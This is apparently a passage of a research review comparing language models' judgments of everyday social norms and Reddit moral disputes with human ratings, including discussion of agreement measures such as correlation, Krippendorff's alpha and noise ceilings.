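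The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour. The correlation between estimated and surveyed ratings across societies averaged only 0.23 to 0.33. For GPT-5, it was 0.62 for kissing but only 0.07 for talking. None of the models reproduced the surveyed difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, even when the prompt was in Arabic.

The models still underestimated the differences when asked directly how appropriate a behaviour was in a given society, rather than what its people would say on average. Prompting in local languages helped modestly. The survey samples were not nationally representative, and on average 70% of respondents were students, but asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved its accuracy.

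When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their answers for the United States, and for the fourth the United States was second closest. A user outside the United States who asks about manners without naming a country may therefore get an answer close to the one the model would give about American norms.

### How people react when someone breaks a norm

Onlookers can respond to the same inappropriate act in different ways. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues studied these responses using 450 short scenarios in which someone breaks a norm. In one published example, a man wears underwear belonging to his friend and brother. The 871 human raters each read three scenarios and said how onlookers would feel, what they would do and what they should do. The onlookers were close friends or family, more distant contacts such as coworkers, or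 strangers. Their possible responses included doing nothing, gossiping, confronting the person and informing an authority.

People expected more restraint from those with weaker ties to the offender. Doing nothing made up 22% of the responses they expected from close friends and family, 38% from acquaintances and 60% from strangers. Verbal or physical confrontation made up 35%, 12.5% and 8% for the same three groups.

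The six models included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus. As a group, they overestimated both gossip and verbal confrontation, and the smaller open models overestimated gossip the most. The proprietary models did shift towards predicting inaction when strangers were involved. When asked what onlookers should do, the models shifted from gossip to confrontation, while people still favoured restraint.

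GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro rated the wrongness and inappropriateness of the acts much as people did, so their mistakes about the response did not come from failing to detect the norm violations. The models also predicted too little sympathy from the offender's close friends and family. Shame and guilt made up about 19% of the emotions that people expected them to feel, but only 4% to 11% of those that the models predicted.

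Rai and colleagues also reduced the answers to whether an onlooker would impose any sanction at all. They scored the models with a measure called F1, which is

F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

Here *P* is the share of the model's predicted sanctions that people also expected, and *R* is the share of people's expected sanctions that the model also predicted. The models' average F1 for predicting what onlookers would do was 0.8 when the onlookers were close friends and family, 0.7 when they were acquaintances and 0.48 when they were strangers. Some of this drop is unsurprising, because F1 tends to be lower for rare outcomes and people seldom expected strangers to intervene. The models predicted gossip and confrontation more often than people did, which is better evidence that the models overpredict punishment.

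The scores measure how closely the models match what people expect onlookers to do, and people may themselves expect harsher reactions than actually occur. If so, the models are even further from how onlookers really behave than from what people expect.

### Punishing slight unfairness

A similar intolerance of small breaches appears in an economic game. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, had 1,017 Chinese-speaking adults watch one player divide 30 points with another. The split was either equal or favoured the first player, ranging from 16 to 14 to 20 to 10. Participants had 10 points each and could reduce the first player's points to zero by giving up a set number of their own, from 0 to 9 depending on the round. Four models played the same 60 rounds, each taking on the age, gender and personality scores of every participant in turn.

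People punished more as the split became more unequal, and less as punishment became more expensive. The models punished far more often. Their rate of punishment jumped between an equal split and one of 16 to 14, then stayed high for more unequal splits. Cost also affected their decisions less than it affected people's, and GPT-3.5 even punished more when punishment was more expensive. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were closer to people than GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3 were.

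Part of the gap may come from the procedure. Before deciding, people and models had to report how they felt about the split. When Liu and colleagues removed that question, punishment fell, and it fell more in three of the four models than in people. People also earned a little real money for the points they kept, while the models had nothing at stake, so it is not very surprising that the models responded weakly to cost. The jump at 16 to 14 is harder to explain this way, since a two-point difference is just as small for a model as for a person.

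All four models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the participants were young, with an average age of 24. But the newer models in the study of norm violations also expected people to act on breaches that most people would ignore.

### Norms in physical settings

People usually apply norms to scenes they can see, not to a phrase such as "read in church". *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,853 questions about 1,077 first-person video clips. In one clip, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud, and the camera wearer could step in to help, keep away or get to dry ground first. The model had to choose the most appropriate of five actions and the best justification for it. People got both right 92.4% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 53.7%, and always choosing the same option would have scored 25.3%.

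The test's design widened this gap. The researchers used AI to write plausible wrong answers and removed questions that a model could answer without seeing the video. Two people then checked each remaining question, and the researchers settled any disagreements. The final questions were therefore ones that people agreed on and that models could not answer using shortcuts, which makes them useful for finding weaknesses but unrepresentative of ordinary scenes.

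Rezaei and colleagues examined the models' reasoning on 100 questions and attributed more than 70% of the errors to reasoning about norms and less than 25% to perception. The two kinds of error can be hard to tell apart. In one of their examples, Gemini 1.5 Pro mistook the scene for a leg-press exercise and chose to help with the lift, which would have been polite if someone had been lifting weights.

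Scores also depend heavily on how hard the questions are. GPT-4o got 39.8% on EgoNormia, but in *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) it answered 98.75% of questions about norms correctly from text and 92.5% from images. Llama 4 Maverick's score dropped more, from 92% with text to about 77% with images. All the models tested there did better with text, which suggests that models struggle with physical settings partly because they have trouble extracting the relevant facts from a picture.

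A model can have difficulty even with a written scene if it has to work out which norm applies. Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026), in *Where Norms and References Collide*, studied requests such as "hand me the mug" when there are several mugs nearby. The speaker presumably wants a clean mug when serving drinks and a dirty one when washing up. The researchers showed 120 such scenes to 210 people and kept the 51 in which their intended object won or tied for the most votes. A program then varied the objects and settings to produce 9,000 scenes.

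GPT-4.1 chose the intended object in 57% of these scenes. This rose to 60% when the prompt added a precise, code-like description of the scene, and to 99.6% when it also listed the norms. Abrams and colleagues conclude that models don't know unstated norms well but can follow norms they are given.

However, the statement that people drink from clean mugs was hardly new information for GPT-4.1. The list may have helped mainly by indicating which consideration the researchers had in mind. People also disagreed with one another, even in the 51 scenes that the researchers kept. They selected only the intended object in 31% to 65% of their answers, depending on the norm. Because people could select several objects, these figures are not directly comparable with GPT-4.1's 57%, but that score is not clearly below what a typical person would get.

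### What models know about ordinary norms

Leading models predict average American ratings of everyday behaviour better than most individual people do, which is direct evidence against the claim that they misread small social situations. Their predictions are less reliable outside the United States, and when a short description leaves out the purpose of an act. Models are also better at identifying norms than at predicting how people react when someone breaks them, since they predict that onlookers will enforce norms that most people would let a stranger break.

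## Agreement with people on who is at fault in everyday disputes

A dispute can take several hundred words to describe, all written by one of the people involved, whereas a scenario such as "reading in church" describes a single act in three words. The reader of a dispute has to work out what happened and then decide whether one party, the other, both or neither was at fault.

People who post about everyday disputes don't label the facts that matter most, so readers have to pick them out. *BayesBench* (2026), a test of how models' judgments change as evidence accumulates, rates each fact from 1 to 5 by how much it affects the verdict. "We agreed to meet at the corner cafe" scores 1, while "I made the decision unilaterally without consulting my partner" scores 5 because it could settle or reverse the verdict by itself.

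A post on r/AmItheAsshole can receive one of five verdicts. "You're the Asshole" blames the poster, "Not the Asshole" blames the other party, "Everyone Sucks Here" blames both, and "No Assholes Here" blames neither. "Not Enough Info" means that the poster left out something decisive. The official verdict comes from the comment with the highest score (upvotes minus downvotes), even if many commenters disagreed with it.

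### Seven models on 10,826 disputes

In *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) gave seven models 10,826 posts from October 2022 to March 2023. They chose those dates to avoid posts the models had seen in training. For each post, each model read the full text and the forum's definitions of the five verdicts, then picked a verdict and explained it in a paragraph.

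In one post, a woman refused to go into a store to buy emergency contraception for her 18-year-old sister, who has social anxiety, and told her to get it herself. The top Reddit comment blamed the woman, arguing that a possible pregnancy is no time for a lesson in confidence. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 also blamed her, while Claude Haiku and PaLM 2 cleared her. GPT-4 and Mistral blamed no one, and Gemma blamed both sisters. Most of the models discussed the sister's anxiety but said little about her need for emergency contraception, which was the deciding fact for the Reddit commenter. Sachdeva and van Nuenen picked this post partly because it divided the models, so it is not typical.

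The table shows how often Reddit and each model gave each verdict. The last column is a measure of agreement with Reddit called Krippendorff's alpha:

| | Other party at fault | Poster at fault | Any other verdict | Alpha with Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 76% | 17% | 7% | – |
| GPT-4 | 75% | 13% | 12% | 0.34 |
| PaLM 2 | 88% | 7% | 5% | 0.21 |
| Claude Haiku | 87% | 8% | 5% | 0.17 |
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 31% | 13% | 0.16 |
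| Gemma 7B | 61% | 15% | 24% | −0.03 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1% | 79% | 20% | −0.29 |
| Mistral 7B | 8% | 6% | 86% | −0.52 |

Alpha corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

An alpha of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters because always blaming the other party would match 76% of Reddit's verdicts. GPT-4 gave each verdict about as often as Reddit did, but its alpha of 0.34 means that it often blamed different people.

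The alphas are best treated as a rough guide. Mistral's published alpha is below about −0.37, the lowest value possible with the shares in the table if the five verdicts are categories with no natural order. This suggests that the calculation treated the verdicts as points on a scale.

The models erred in different directions. Claude Haiku and PaLM 2 cleared the poster too often, while GPT-3.5 blamed the poster nearly twice as often as Reddit did. Llama 2 blamed almost everyone who posted. Gemma blamed both parties in 24% of posts, compared with about 2% for Reddit. Forum members use "asshole" simply to assign fault, but Mistral's explanations often discussed whether the word was a fair description of anybody, so some of its disagreement with Reddit is about vocabulary.

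The four proprietary models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude Haiku and PaLM 2, also disagreed with one another. Alpha ranged from 0.13 to 0.33 between pairs of models, and from 0.60 to 0.89 when the same model was asked repeatedly. Most of their differences were therefore stable differences in judgment rather than random variation. All seven models are now several generations old.

### Disagreements over no fault and shared fault

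Some disagreements are milder than others. For example, if Reddit blames the other party and a model blames no one, both clear the poster. The shares in the table limit how many disagreements can involve a verdict of no fault, shared fault or too little information.

Mistral gave these verdicts in 86% of posts and Reddit in only 7%, so they account for at least four-fifths of Mistral's disagreements with Reddit. Llama 2, by contrast, blamed the poster so often that in more than half of all posts it must have done so when Reddit blamed only the other party.

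GPT-4 falls in between. It assigned no fault or shared fault in about 12% of posts, compared with about 4% for Reddit, so the two must have differed over these verdicts in at least 8% of posts. All three verdicts could account for disagreement in at most 19% of posts, and only if GPT-4 and Reddit never used them on the same post. For Claude Haiku and PaLM 2, the maximum is about 11%. Verdicts of shared or no fault therefore explain some of the better models' disagreement with Reddit, but they cannot explain why Claude Haiku and PaLM 2 blamed posters only about half as often as Reddit did.

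### The values in the explanations

Sachdeva and van Nuenen also trained classifiers to detect six themes in the explanations: fairness, feelings, harm, honesty, obligations within relationships, and social norms. Harm was the most common theme. The models generally appealed to fairness more often than Redditors did, and Redditors appealed more to feelings.

GPT-4 cleared the poster 15% more often when its explanation mentioned fairness. Claude Haiku cleared the poster nearly 30% less often when its explanation mentioned feelings, and Redditors also tended to clear the poster less often when they mentioned feelings. A model that gives less weight to feelings might therefore be too lenient, but the explanations are not enough to establish this, because they may not reflect how the model reached its verdict.

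### Changing the wording, the narrator or the format

A single verdict is weak evidence of how a model judges a dispute if different wording from the poster would have changed it. To find out how often this happens, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave four later models 2,939 posts from early 2025. They asked for a verdict on each original post three times and used the most common answer as the baseline. Then they had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrite the posts in 11 ways.

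Three of the rewrites were surface edits that removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant detail, such as the weather. Two changed the narration. One kept the first person but dropped the forum's slang, and the other told the story in the third person about "the main person". The remaining six added a persuasive sentence, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted."

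In a smaller test, van Nuenen and Sachdeva kept each post the same and changed the format of the evaluation. They asked for the explanation before the verdict, moved the instructions to the system prompt (where developers put standing instructions), or sent the post with no instructions. The table shows how often each model's verdict changed. The first row gives the share of posts on which a model's three baseline answers were not all the same.

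| Change | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (asked again) | 4% | 6% | 13% | 10% |
| Surface edit | 7% | 7% | 8% | 8% |
| Persuasive sentence | 12% | 11% | 11% | 10% |
| Narration | 17% | 23% | 27% | 30% |
| Explanation first | 21% | 13% | 27% | 30% |
| Instructions moved | 39% | 11% | 19% | 21% |
| No instructions | 47% | 53% | 51% | 69% |

Surface edits changed the models' judgments little beyond their ordinary inconsistency. People are not perfectly consistent either. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, participants in the control group changed, or became less confident in, 5.3% of their judgments within minutes, though they had learned nothing about other people's opinions.

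Changing the narration had a much larger effect, but the narrator may not be responsible for all of it. The researchers also changed the instructions and the names of the verdicts to suit the new version, and changes of format can alter verdicts by themselves.

The format results probably overstate how unstable models are on ordinary posts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva chose equal numbers of posts for four verdicts, so in half of them GPT-4.1 had blamed both parties or neither, which were the least stable verdicts throughout the study. The paper gives the rate of change for no-fault verdicts as 30% in one passage and 54% in another, but they are the least stable in both.

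The last row needs further caution because, without instructions, the models wrote free-form advice that another model had to sort into the five verdicts. Human checkers agreed with its choice only about half the time, but they agreed much more often on whether the advice implicated the poster. The fall in how often models blamed the poster alone, from 38% of cases with the standard instructions to 9% with none, is therefore more reliable than the exact rate of change. People who ask a chatbot for advice seldom supply a list of verdicts, so the standard test may make models look more willing to blame the user than they are in practice.

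Rewording the end of a post can change the verdict. In one post, a man questioned his girlfriend's request for caffeinated tea because caffeine had often made her severely anxious. Three of the four models blamed neither of them. When the man's closing question became "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. This kind of self-justification raised the rate of blame by 1.9 percentage points on average, so the models did not simply accept posters' opinions of themselves.

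Across all the rewrites, 58% of the changed verdicts reversed whether the poster was blamed or cleared, while the other 42% left that outcome the same. Most of GPT-4.1's changes were not reversals, but 78% of Qwen's were. Changing the format still altered 19% of reasoning models' verdicts.

Models' verdicts can also depend on the gender of the people involved. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2026) varied the gender of each party in 11,270 disputes on which at least 70% of the forum agreed. Changing one person's gender altered 5% of Llama 3.1 70B's verdicts, 11% of GPT-5 mini's and 19% of Qwen-32B's. For each model, between 64% and 73% of the changes favoured women, whereas random variation would have split them evenly.

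The other party's gender influenced the models' verdicts more than the poster's did. In one dispute, a man refused to move near his partner's university because the degree seemed unlikely to justify the extra rent and debt. All four models cleared him when the partner was a boyfriend, but three blamed him when the partner was a girlfriend.

### Stories that have nothing to do with the case

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested whether morally irrelevant short stories placed before moral questions affected the models' answers. In an unpleasant story, a foul-smelling drunk man grabs the reader's sleeve outside a train station. In a pleasant one, the reader enjoys coffee and a newspaper on a Saturday morning.

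The questions came from three collections. The first contained choices between two actions. Some were clear-cut, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, and others were ambiguous, such as whether to respect a relative's wish for assisted suicide. The second, Norm Bank, contained short everyday situations that the models had to call good, acceptable or wrong. The third contained 250 Reddit disputes.

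For each question, Shaw and colleagues measured how much the story changed the probability the model gave to an answer. The table shows the average size of that change after unpleasant stories, in percentage points, for the answer "wrong" in everyday situations and "Not the Asshole" in Reddit disputes.

| Model | Clear-cut choices | Ambiguous choices | Short everyday situations | Reddit disputes |
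|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1 | 11 | 35 | 12 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 3 | 16 | 48 | 22 |
| Qwen3 4B | 5 | 20 | 27 | 28 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31 | 16 | 33 | 7 |

These figures measure shifts in the probability of a verdict, which can happen without the verdict changing. If the probability of "wrong" falls from 95% to 65%, the shift is 30 points, but "wrong" is still the most likely answer.

Three of the four models shifted least on clear-cut choices and much more on ambiguous ones, although both kinds include matters of life and death. The short everyday situations produced the largest shifts in every model except Qwen, which shifted about as much on Reddit disputes. After an unpleasant story, the average probability GPT-4.1 gave to "wrong" rose from 55% to 87%.

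The tests differed in other ways, so this may not mean that models are less reliable on everyday situations. The everyday situations had three possible answers, while the choices had two. The stories also appeared in the system prompt for everyday situations and Reddit disputes, but in the question for the choices. Neutral stories also moved GPT-4.1's probability of "wrong" by 23 points on average, so the unpleasantness of the other stories was only part of the cause.

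On Reddit disputes, the stories had no consistent effect. Unpleasant ones made Qwen blame the poster less and GPT-4.1 blame the poster slightly more, though the shift in GPT-4.1 was not statistically significant. Shaw and colleagues suggest that a story's mood has less predictable effects when the case already contains much irrelevant detail. They tested mostly small models and no people, so their results do not show whether people would be steadier than the models.

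### Reddit as the human standard

A model can fail to match Reddit's judgments because Reddit's users don't represent people in general. Sachdeva and van Nuenen say that Redditors are mostly young and male and tend to be educated and liberal or libertarian, and they assume that the forum's members are similar. That assumption is hard to check because commenters usually don't give their age or gender. *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy* (2026), which draws on 36.9 million comments from the forum, has to estimate these traits from what the commenters posted elsewhere.

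The voters may also share some of the models' biases. *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (2021) found that the forum was more likely to blame posters who described themselves as men. Those men may have behaved worse, but the models may also have learned to favour women from judgments like these. In that case, correcting the bias could lower a model's agreement with Reddit.

The voting system hides much of the disagreement among commenters. *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* counted about 1.26 million verdicts in comments, and 14% of them blamed both parties or neither. Only about 4% of the top comments in Sachdeva and van Nuenen's data did. The comparison is loose because the two sets of posts come from different periods, but GPT-4's rate of 12% is closer to the rate among all comments than to the rate among top comments. GPT-4 may seem to overuse these verdicts partly because the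 official verdict leaves out some commenters' opinions.

Votes can also influence later judgments. When Chen and colleagues showed participants how Reddit users had split, the participants changed or became less confident in 15.9% of their judgments, about three times the rate in the control group. The rate was 27.3% among participants who learned that they were in the minority.

Commenters on the forum itself seem to conform only partly to the official verdict. *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations* (Goglia, Vega and Gandelli, 2025) compared comments before and after the verdict appeared in more than 6,000 discussions. Later commenters kept to the verdict's general direction, positive or negative, but did not converge on the same verdict. This makes herding after the announcement less of a concern, though earlier comments could already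 have influenced one another.

More votes cannot make up for what the poster leaves out. Even basic facts are often missing. *Don't Downvote A$$$$$$s!!* (2021) found that 64% of the forum's posts gave people's ages and genders in a standard form, compared with more than 90% on another Reddit forum, r/relationships. Posters may also omit facts that make them look bad.

Suppose Dana writes that her brother Leo texted her the night before his job interview to ask for her car keys. She refused because she needed the car herself, and he missed the interview. Most readers would probably say she wasn't at fault, because the car is hers and he seems to have asked at the last minute. But Dana left out that she had promised him the car two weeks earlier. If she had included that, readers would know Leo was only arranging to collect the keys, and most would blame Dana for breaking her promise.

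A model that read only Dana's version could agree with every voter and still clear someone who was at fault. The verdict "Not Enough Info" is meant for such cases, but it was the official verdict on only about 2% of the posts in Sachdeva and van Nuenen's data, and GPT-4 almost never chose it. If a model asked whether Dana had promised Leo the car, a test based on Reddit's verdict would mark its answer wrong.

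## Whether the gap comes from stakes, from human disagreement or from the measure

A model's agreement score depends on the cases and the measure used, as well as on how the model judges. Dramatic and everyday cases may differ in how much people's ratings vary from case to case and in how much people disagree about each case. Either difference could make a model score better on one kind of case even if the stakes had no effect on its judgment.

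### A correlation of 0.95

*Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) reported a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's moral ratings of 464 short scenarios and people's average ratings. This is one of the best-known figures for moral agreement between a model and people. The scenarios came from five published papers and ranged from yelling at a server and stealing a parking space to saving someone from being hit by a car. Ratings ran from −4 (very immoral) to 4 (very moral).

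The researchers had first shown the model 16 other scenarios as examples, and they checked that it had not memorised the rest. They called the result "just one anecdote" and suggested that moral judgments might be easy to predict because many scenarios have obvious features, such as a deliberate act and a vulnerable victim, that largely settle what people think.

GPT-3.5 differed from people where intuitions compete. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but the model did not. It also judged the killing of enemies in war more harshly than people did. The level of stakes cannot be what these two exceptions have in common, because little depends on whom a coach cheers for, while killing in war is extremely serious.

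Matthew Grizzard and colleagues later tested the same version of GPT-3.5, along with GPT-4o, on 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations that 940 people had rated. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), ChatGPT's ratings again correlated highly with people's but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. ChatGPT tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse.

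The models also gave many situations the same score. One used only nine different scores for all 60 situations and the other used 16, while the human averages took 57 different values. Part of this difference comes from averaging, since the average of many people's ratings is usually a fraction even if each person picks a whole number. But a model still misses a distinction when it gives the same score to two acts that people rate very differently.

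### Why the correlation falls when cases are alike

A high correlation is compatible with 52 clear gaps because correlation ignores some kinds of error. It also depends on how different the cases are from one another. Suppose that *T* is people's average rating of a scenario, and that the model's rating is *T* + *E*, where the error *E* is unrelated to *T*. The correlation is the covariance of the two ratings divided by the product of their standard deviations. Since *E* is unrelated to *T*, the covariance is Var(*T*), and the variance of the model's ratings is Var(*T*) + Var(*E*). The correlation is therefore

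*r* = Var(*T*) / √[Var(*T*) × (Var(*T*) + Var(*E*))] = √[Var(*T*) / (Var(*T*) + Var(*E*))].

Suppose the model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.8 points. In a set of cases that runs from cruelty to heroism, people's averages might have a standard deviation of 2.5, which gives *r* = √(6.25/6.89) = 0.95. In a set of small favours and minor discourtesies, the standard deviation might be only 0.8, which gives *r* = √(0.64/1.28) = 0.71. The model is equally accurate on both sets, but someone who compared only the correlations would conclude that it understood serious acts much better. Statisticians call this range restriction.

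The effect depends on how much the ratings vary, which can be a lot or a little whether the stakes are high or low. A set containing only murders would also have a narrow range, because people would rate nearly all of them as very wrong. Everyday behaviour can have a wide range, since people consider some harmless acts perfectly fitting and others shocking. GPT-5 accounted for 91% of the variance in people's ratings of Strimling and colleagues' 555 everyday scenarios, a correlation of about 0.95.

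Mean absolute error does not have this problem, but it can mislead in the opposite direction if a model exaggerates. For example, a second imaginary model multiplies every human average by 1.3 and adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3. The table compares the two models on both sets of cases, assuming that the human averages in each set centre on zero. The typical error is the square root of the average squared difference from people's ratings.

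| Imaginary model | Cases | Correlation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error only | Wide range | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| Random error only | Narrow range | 0.71 | 0.8 |
| Exaggerates by 30% | Wide range | above 0.99 | 0.8 |
| Exaggerates by 30% | Narrow range | 0.96 | 0.4 |

The exaggerating model has a higher correlation on the wide set but a smaller error on the narrow one. Two researchers could therefore test it on the same cases and disagree about whether it was better at extreme or mild ones, if one measured correlation and the other measured error. ChatGPT tends to rate good acts as better and bad acts as worse than people do, which suggests that exaggeration is common in practice.

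Studies of dramatic cases rarely use the same measure as studies of everyday ones, and there is no way to convert between the distances that bin Ahmad and Takemoto calculated and the rating errors that Strimling and colleagues measured.

### The same effect in published ratings

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) retested 30 of the scenarios that Dillion and colleagues had used. About half of the 374 American participants rated the original scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). GPT-4o-mini's ratings correlated with these participants' average ratings at 0.99. But the published averages imply that the two sets of ratings differed by an average of 0.9 points, because the model rated nearly every good act as better than people did and every bad act as worse.

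The researchers published the average for each scenario, so it is possible to calculate the correlation separately for the acts that people considered ethical and unethical:

| Scenarios | Standard deviation of people's averages | Correlation with GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 2.9 | 0.99 |
| 14 unethical acts | 0.4 | 0.56 |
| 16 ethical acts | 0.3 | −0.09 |

The overall figure mostly reflects the difference between good acts and bad ones. A program that rated every ethical act 1 and every unethical act −1 would also have a correlation of 0.99 with people's average ratings. GPT-4o-mini did much worse at distinguishing better acts from worse ones within each group. These within-group correlations are imprecise because they are based on only 14 or 16 cases, but they show that an overall correlation of 0.99 can reveal little about finer distinctions.

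The ratings also show that people can judge two acts about equally wrong even when one does far more harm. People gave an average of −2.4 to closing an elevator door before an elderly neighbour could get in, and −2.3 to breaking a wounded combatant's hand to get information. A researcher who sorted scenarios by rating would therefore group torture with making a neighbour wait briefly.

A lower correlation can also reflect a real failure. The other participants rated versions in which Schröder and colleagues had changed a few words and, with them, the meaning:

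| Original act | Changed detail | People's average | GPT-4o-mini's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing an elevator door on an elderly neighbour | The neighbour becomes a mosquito | −2.4 → 1.2 | −3.5 → −3.3 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | "Wrongfully" becomes "rightfully" | 2.6 → −1.4 | 3.9 → 3.8 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats | The cats become rats | −2.8 → 1.2 | −4.0 → −1.6 |

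GPT-4o-mini's correlation with people fell to 0.53 on the reworded scenarios. Some of that fall comes from range restriction, because the standard deviation of people's average ratings dropped from 2.9 to 1.3. But according to the range restriction formula, the narrower range alone would have lowered the correlation only to about 0.95. The mean absolute error also rose from 0.9 to 2.8 points, so the model's ratings of the new versions really were further from people's.

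Many of these rewordings are bizarre, including one that mentions an elderly mosquito, and the instructions warned participants that some would be. They show that GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, often missed a decisive detail in an unfamiliar sentence. They are weaker evidence about ordinary situations, which rarely include such strange details.

### Noise in the human ratings

Sampling error in a survey also limits the correlation that even a perfect model could reach. If *n* people rate a scenario and their individual ratings have a standard deviation of σ, the average has a sampling variance of σ²/*n*. A model that knew the population's true average *T* would then have a correlation with the survey of

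maximum *r* = √[Var(*T*) / (Var(*T*) + σ²/*n*)].

This maximum is often called the noise ceiling. Its formula has the same form as the earlier one, with survey error in place of model error, so it too is lower when the cases are alike. Suppose that ten people rate each scenario and that their ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, so σ²/*n* is 0.4. The ceiling is then 0.97 for the set with a standard deviation of 2.5 and 0.78 for the set with a standard deviation of 0.8. On the second set, a model with a correlation of 0.75 would be close to the ceiling.

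If the sampling error and the model's error are unrelated, the two effects multiply, and the observed correlation is the correlation the model would have with the true averages times the noise ceiling. The imaginary model with an error of 0.8 points would therefore score 0.95 × 0.97 = 0.92 on the wide set and 0.71 × 0.78 = 0.55 on the narrow one. Sampling error widens the gap between its scores from 0.24 to 0.37, even though the model's accuracy is unchanged.

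More raters raise the ceiling, and surveys with hundreds of people per scenario nearly remove the problem. For example, noise cannot explain GPT-4o-mini's result on the 16 ethical acts, because each average came from nearly 200 people, which kept the ceiling above 0.9 despite the narrow range.

A narrow range of scores also lowers the correlation between one person and another. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 experts and a language model scored the same material. Nearly all the scores were close to the top of the scale, leaving little variation to rank. The average rank correlation between two experts was 0.16. A model's correlation of 0.3 with the experts would be low compared with a perfect 1, but higher than the experts' average correlation with each other.

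For this reason, a fair test compares the model with a person on the same cases. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) does this for language models that grade other programs' work. It measures how well one human rater agrees with the rest, and how well the model agrees with the human raters' pooled judgment. On summaries of computer code, GPT-4-turbo scored significantly below the human standard, even on the items where the raters agreed most. A model's high score on easy items may therefore still fall below the human standard, because people score higher on them too.

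### How far people disagree

People's ratings can vary because they hold different views, as well as because of noise. Disagreement pulls the average towards the middle of the scale. If everyone considers an act extremely unethical, the average is −4, but if a quarter of people consider it neutral instead, the average rises to −3. A model that always answers −4 would match the average exactly in the first case and be one point off in the second.

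A similar pattern appears in Schröder and colleagues' data. GPT-4o-mini's average ratings for 14 unethical acts were all between −3.5 and −4, so the size of its error depended mainly on how far people's average was above −4. It was off by 0.5 points on a babysitter who shakes a crying baby nearly to death and by 1.5 points on the execution of surrendering troops. Both acts are lethal or nearly so, but people disagreed much more about the troops. Across all 30 original scenarios, the model's error correlates at about 0.8 with the standard deviation of people's ratings.

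*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* examines consensus in everyday disputes. Russo and colleagues collected posts from r/AmItheAsshole from the second half of 2024 and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite them without the forum's language. To make models less likely to repeat verdicts from their training data, they kept only the 7.2% of rewritten posts that the model never recognised as coming from the forum. The remaining 1,618 dilemmas had 51,776 human judgments of whether the person's behaviour was acceptable, about 32 per dilemma.

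They asked each of ten models about a dilemma as many times as there were human judgments of it. Their measure of disagreement was

Δ = |share of people who answered "acceptable" − share of the model's answers that were "acceptable"|,

so that 0 is a perfect match. The best GPT models averaged 0.25 and Claude models 0.28. A panel that combined the answers of different models did slightly better, at 0.22. Telling the models to answer as forum members of a particular age and gender did not help.

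The models matched people well when at least 90% of commenters agreed, but the match steadily worsened as consensus fell. When commenters were almost evenly divided, Δ reached about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.3 for the panel, and even the best models often gave one verdict nearly every time, usually "acceptable".

Much of this decline follows from the measure. If a share *c* of people give the majority verdict, a model that gives the same verdict every time has

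Δ = 1 − *c*,

which is 0.05 when 95% of people agree and 0.45 when 55% do. The dilemmas were spread almost evenly over the levels of consensus, so such a model would average about 0.25, the same as the best GPT models. A model could therefore produce the whole pattern without ever siding with the minority.

Small samples account for a little more of the gap. If two groups of 32 people came from an evenly split population, their shares would differ by about 0.10 on average. If 95% of the population agreed, the difference would be about 0.04. So even a second group of commenters would match the first less closely on divisive dilemmas.

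Models' answers still vary less than people's. Someone who described a divisive quarrel to 32 acquaintances would hear both verdicts, but might hear only one after asking a chatbot 32 times. This lack of variety does no harm to someone who wants to know what most people think, but it could badly mislead someone who wants to know whether reasonable people would object.

The models' explanations were also less varied than people's. Russo and colleagues used software to identify the values mentioned in each explanation and sorted them into 60 groups. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of the models' mentions but 35.2% of people's. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions, compared with 5.5% of people's. Some narrowing is expected when a few models are compared with a large crowd of commenters. But nine of the ten most common values were the same for models and people, so the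 models mostly relied on popular values and neglected rarer ones.

Changing the prompt removed much of the gap. When the researchers gave the models sets of values that people often mention in disputes on the same topic, the match with people's judgments improved by 64.3%. The models could therefore produce a wider range of verdicts than they did by default.

These dilemmas are all everyday ones, so the results do not show that low stakes cause disagreement between models and people. Dickerson and colleagues found a similar pattern in their kidney cases, where lives were at stake.

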